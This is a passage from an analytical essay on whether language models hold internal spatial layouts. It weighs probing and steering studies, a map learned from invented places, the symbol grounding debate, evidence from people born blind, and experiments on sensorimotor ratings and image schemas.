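Tehenan and colleagues also report that activations for the first object in a sentence formed clusters that largely matched its stated position. But Llama processes text from left to right, so in "The cup is above the table", its activations at "cup" can't yet reflect where the sentence places the cup. The reported activations must therefore reflect a later word or an earlier sentence, and it is unclear which.

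*Polar probe linearly decodes semantic structures from LLMs* (2026) partly answers the objection about words. Its probes, trained on tightly controlled sentences about layouts, also did much better than chance on more natural sentences in English, French, Spanish and Italian, where the wording of the relations varied. A probe that only detected a few English words shouldn't do that well on them.

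### Steering towards "behind"

Tehenan and colleagues then asked the model where the object was and added their directions to the activations just before it answered. In 100 attempts for each relation, the model gave the intended answer every time for "above", "below" and "left", 79 times for "right", 62 for "in front" and 5 for "behind".

They suggest that "in front of" is harder to steer because it consists of several tokens. That explanation doesn't fit the results well, because "behind" is a single word and did worst, while "to the left of" has several words and never failed.

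The successes are evidence that these directions affect the model's output. But the researchers counted an answer as correct if it contained the intended word, so the intervention may only have made the word "above" more likely. A stricter test would change one relation and check another. If the cup is above the table and the book is to the left of the cup, the book is above and to the left of the table. After an intervention that moves the cup below the table, a model that uses a layout should output that the book is below and to the left of the table.

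The interventions in *Polar probe linearly decodes semantic structures from LLMs* had their strongest effects in the middle layers. This is somewhat better evidence than an effect from intervening just before the answer, because the model still had more processing to do. However, the study again measured the probability of a particular token.

### Three tasks in three languages

An, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *From Human Cognition to Neural Activations*, split spatial reasoning into three basic operations and wrote a task for each:

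- Composition combines relations such as "A is left of B" and "B is above C".
- Transformation tracks which way someone faces after a series of turns.
- Updating follows a point through moves, rotations, reflections and changes of scale.

They wrote separate questions in English, Chinese and Arabic instead of translating them, with 200 test questions per task in each language. The models had to choose an answer without writing out any steps. The table also gives the English probe score, R², which is 1 for perfect predictions of the position or heading and 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average.

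| | Composition | Transformation | Updating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, correct (English / Chinese / Arabic) | 49% / 48% / 31% | 28% / 28% / 26% | 62% / 53% / 58% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, best probe score | 0.37 | −0.01 | 0.40 |
| Llama 3 8B, correct (English / Chinese / Arabic) | 4% / 0% / 4% | 2% / 3% / 3% | 2% / 0% / 1% |
| Llama 3 8B, best probe score | 0.38 | −0.01 | 0.39 |

Positions were about as easy to read out of Llama as out of Qwen, although Llama got almost every question wrong. An and colleagues describe scores of 23% to 28% on transformation as near chance, so Llama did far worse than guessing and probably failed to answer in the required format. Its wrong answers therefore may not mean that it held the positions but didn't use them.

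Qwen's answers on transformation were more consistent with its probe results. Its accuracy was close to chance, and the probes found no trace of the heading. Its wrong answers tended to be common directions such as north and east.

An and colleagues conclude that spatial information forms in the middle layers, fades before the end, and is only weakly connected to the answer. The fading may be harmless, since the last layers only have to produce the letter of the chosen option. The probe results also need checking, because Qwen's peak score for updating is about 0.25 in the text but 0.40 in the table. The table also lists layer 31 as the best for the base version of Qwen, which has only 28 layers.

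The results of their interventions are mixed too. In the updating task, patching the middle layers with activations for a different position moved Qwen's answers towards that position, which is good evidence that Qwen uses the position information in those layers. They also removed the features that seemed most spatial, and report that accuracy fell by 14.5% on updating and 29% on transformation, while removing other features made almost no difference. But Qwen's best score on transformation was 28%, so it can't have lost 29 percentage points. If it lost 29% of its score, it fell from about chance to somewhat below chance, which tells us little about an ability that Qwen didn't have.

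The tasks shared only 12% to 18% of their spatial features. If that holds up in larger models, it is evidence against a single internal map used for every kind of spatial question. The three languages also relied on partly different features, even where scores were similar. An and colleagues suggest that writing out steps may help because it stores intermediate positions outside the model. That would fit the large gains reasoning models made on the composition tables.

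### A map of 1,024 invented places

Gurnee and Tegmark used real places, so it's hard to know what in the training text gave Llama 2 its map. In *Can LLMs Learn to Map the World from Local Descriptions?*, Xia, Chen and colleagues (2025) controlled the text. They scattered 1,024 places with made-up names over a square 100 km wide. They then further trained a very small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, on sentences that gave the distance and compass bearing from one place to another, but never a place's coordinates.

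After training on 80% of the pairs, the model predicted the remaining distances with an average error of 0.11%. After training on 40%, the error was 2.63%. A probe trained on nine-tenths of the places located the others to within 1.2 km on average, compared with 39 km before the model was given the descriptions. The distances between the places' activations, which can be measured without a probe, also closely followed the distances on the map.

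This is stronger evidence than the sentences about cups and tables, because the text didn't contain the coordinates. The model had to work them out by combining statements, and it needed a great many. Even with 40% of the pairs, the training text related each place to about 400 others. A person with a map could mark a new place from one sentence giving its distance and bearing from a known place.

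The model's map was also too rough for some purposes. After Xia and colleagues trained it on descriptions of shortest routes, it found the exact shortest route for 84% of new pairs of places, each of which it had already seen at the start or end of other routes. But when they changed one step of a route so that it followed a different road, the model chose a usable road for the next step only 12% of the time. On ordinary routes, a probe could read the model's current position to within about 3 km, which isn't precise enough to identify the road because the roads were 1 km apart.

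Xia and colleagues didn't change the model's activations, so they can't say whether it used its map to answer. They also note that the training wiped out the model's general language abilities. The descriptions used metres and degrees, such as "1,000 metres, 30 degrees", so the study doesn't show that a model could learn a map from phrases like "just past the church, on the left".

### Can other words explain "above"?

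A dictionary might define "above" as "higher than", "higher" as "further up", and "up" as "towards a place above". Someone who knew none of these words could follow the definitions from one to the next without learning what any of them meant. In 1990, the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad called this the symbol grounding problem, the question of whether symbols can get their meaning from other symbols alone or whether some of them must connect to what we perceive. In 2020, Emily Bender and Alexander Koller similarly argued that a language model trained only on the form of language can't learn meaning, because meaning relates words to something outside language.

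The argument seems especially strong for spatial words, because people learn "in" by putting things into boxes, and their choice between "this" and "that" depends partly on how far they can reach. Trott writes in *Humans, LLMs, and the symbol grounding problem (pt. 1)* that if understanding language requires simulating bodily experience, we can reject the claim that text-only models understand it without running any tests. That conclusion follows, but whether understanding requires such simulation is disputed.

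The usual reply is that text carries much of the world's structure because people write about the world. Towns that are close together tend to appear in the same sentences. Max Louwerse and Rolf Zwaan reported in 2009 that such patterns encode geography, and Louwerse and Nick Benesh found in 2012 that the text of *The Lord of the Rings* encodes the geography of Middle-earth. Middle-earth is a more exact example because its places are invented. Gemini's success at labelling drawings it couldn't see suggests that text also contains a good deal about cups and tables, though the English labels in its prompt weaken that evidence.

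Text does leave open which side "left" refers to. In a mirror image of the world where every description kept its wording, "left" would refer to what we call the right-hand side, and "east" and "west" would trade places too. Every true sentence would still be true. For example, if A was left of B, B would still be right of A, and someone facing north would still have east on their right. A model that had learned the mirror image would answer every question in text correctly and go wrong only when it had to interpret a photograph or move a robot's arm.

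Harnad, Bender and Koller are therefore right about a limit that more text can't overcome, but it is a narrow one. Most of the mistakes that models make with spatial words, such as misjudging whose left a speaker means, show up in text, and a mirror image wouldn't cause them.

### People born blind

People who have never seen are the closest human comparison for a model trained without pictures, although they have touch, hearing and a body that moves. In Struiksma, Noordzij and colleagues (2011), *Spatial Language Processing in the Blind*, 13 blind and 13 sighted people listened to pairs of short descriptions and judged whether both described the same situation, as "Fien is left of Max" and "Max is right of Fien" do. Twelve of the blind people had been blind from birth, and the thirteenth had no memory of seeing.

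Blind and sighted participants both got over 90% right, with no significant difference between the groups. The blind participants were slower when the second sentence reversed the names, while the sighted participants were about equally fast in both cases. In both groups, "left" and "right" activated the same area on the left side of the brain more than "together with" did. That area also responded to "taller" and "older", so it may process comparisons in general, not only spatial ones.

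The task was also easy. People can solve it by swapping the names and replacing "left" with "right", without imagining where Fien is, and language models are good at converses too. Broader evidence supports the same conclusion, however. The review *Missing images* describes an analysis of 31 studies, which found that blind and sighted people use largely overlapping brain structures for spatial tasks. The review concludes that people born blind represent space and find their way as well as sighted people, though they may take longer to learn a layout. *The Topo-Speech sensory substitution system as a method of conveying spatial information* cites evidence that spoken descriptions can give people as good a sense of a layout as sounds from the objects themselves.

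Sight seems to affect what people choose to say. Mamus, Speed and colleagues (2023), in *Lack of Visual Experience Affects Multimodal Language Production*, asked 21 blind, 21 blindfolded and 21 sighted Turkish speakers to describe sound recordings of someone walking, running or limping to or from a door or a lift. Compared with sighted people, the blind speakers said more about the path and less about the manner of movement, and they divided the path into more parts, with more landmarks. In an earlier study that Mamus and colleagues quote, a blind child described a school corridor door by door ("then you'll see 106, then 108"), while a sighted child just said to turn left near the staircase.

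People can learn to use "left" and "right" correctly without vision. This weakens any argument that learning spatial language requires pictures, but it is weak evidence about a system with no senses at all, because a blind child still learns "in" by reaching into boxes.

### Smelling flowers by reading about them

*Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) compared human and model ratings of about 4,442 words. Some ratings measured general qualities, such as how exciting or concrete a word is. Others measured how much people experience what the word refers to through each of six senses, or through actions with each of five parts of the body.

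Xu and colleagues compared four models with the human ceiling. In 16 of 28 comparisons for the general qualities, they found no sign that the model fell short of it, but this was true of only 4 of 24 comparisons for the senses and 2 of 20 for actions. Those six sensory and action results all came from GPT-4.

GPT-4 was trained on images as well as text, and it improved on GPT-3.5 most in the dimensions that people associate with vision. Xu and colleagues take this as a sign that images help. But GPT-4 differed from GPT-3.5 in many other ways, and a later result is hard to reconcile with theirs. *How Does Fine-Tuning Improve Sensorimotor Representations in Large Language Models?* (Wu, Conde and colleagues, 2026) found a correlation of −0.08 between people's visual ratings and those of GPT-4o-mini, which also accepts images.

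Wu and colleagues then trained GPT-4o-mini on human ratings, presented as text. Across the senses and actions together, the match between the model's pattern of similarities among words and the human pattern rose from 0.19 to 0.72. Training on Dutch ratings alone raised the match for English words to 0.58. The model learned which words people associate with smell without having that sense. However, this took thousands of ratings from people who have it, so the result doesn't show that ordinary text contains enough information.

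The gap hasn't closed in newer models either. *The Grounding Gap* (2026) repeated two experiments in which people list the properties of abstract concepts, and found a large and consistent difference between people and 21 models, including some of the most advanced. None of these studies tested spatial words, but they suggest that text contains less information about what we do with our bodies than about how we feel. That matters for "in" and "on" if understanding those words depends on handling objects.

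### What "on" has to do with pressure

An older study, *Exploring Spatial Schema Intuitions in Large Language and Vision Models* (Wicke and Wachowiak, 2024), comes closer to spatial language. It repeated three experiments on intuitions about image schemas, using language models. Image schemas are basic patterns, such as support and balance, that some linguists believe infants learn from physical experience and adults reuse in abstract language. On this view, someone who has felt a table hold up a cup can then speak of emotional support.

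In the experiment on "on", first published in 2001, 24 students rated how strongly each of a set of phrases relates to five ideas, on a scale from 1 to 7. The instructions explained each idea with "the book is on the desk", in which the desk supports the book. These are the correlations between the models' ratings and the students':

| | Support | Pressure | Constraint | Covering | Visibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
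| GPT-4 | 0.62 | 0.37 | 0.47 | 0.68 | 0.62 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.48 | 0.79 | 0.60 | 0.46 | 0.69 |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.32 | 0.72 | 0.37 | 0.41 | 0.38 |

A similar experiment on "stand", with phrases such as "stand the test of time", gave average correlations of 0.63 for GPT-4 and 0.58 for GPT-3.5.

In the third experiment, 173 students had matched 30 verbs to arrows pointing up, down, left or right. Wicke and Wachowiak compared only whether people and models chose a vertical or a horizontal arrow. GPT-4's correlation with people was 0.58 when the options were words, about 0.82 when they were arrow characters in the text, and about 0.57 when a version that accepts images was given the original drawings. Two open models that process images showed no correlation. Wicke and Wachowiak attribute this to the abstract drawings, which look nothing like the photographs such models train on.

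These correlations are moderate to strong, even though the models have no bodily experience. It's hard to say how close the models come to human agreement, because there is no figure for how well two groups of students would match each other. The original papers may also have been in the models' training data, though Wicke and Wachowiak think it unlikely that the models learned the results that way.

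Some of the disagreement came from the procedure, because the students could compare phrases, whereas the models saw one at a time. GPT-4 rated the link between balance and "the clock stands on the mantle" as 1, while people averaged 4.46. When the prompt also included "stand in awe", its rating for the clock rose to 4. GPT-4's lack of a body can't explain this error, since adding a second phrase to the prompt removed it.

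### What would prove each side wrong?

If a model holds a usable layout, an intervention that moves one object should change every answer that depends on that object's position. If moving the cup changes only the word the model gives for the cup, and not the position it infers from the cup for the book, then that model doesn't hold a usable layout. This is the result to expect if models only associate words. That view would be wrong if the answer about the book changed too, including with wording and invented names that were new to the model.

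The dispute about learning from text is harder to test, because some versions of the argument yield no predictions. If "meaning" by definition requires a link to the world, no test score could count against Bender and Koller, and the disagreement is about how to use a word. The testable version is that a model trained only on text will keep making mistakes that experience would prevent. That would be false if a text-only model responded as people do to situations they seldom write about, such as a wire holding a ping-pong ball above the rim of a bowl.

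The view that text is enough would be damaged if the gap between models and people persisted as the amount of text grew, but closed quickly once a model also learned from pictures or a robot's movements. Testing this would require two models with the same design and the same text, only one of which also learned from images or movement, and both would have to answer the same questions in words. Comparing GPT-4 with GPT-3.5 can't settle the question because they differ in too many ways.
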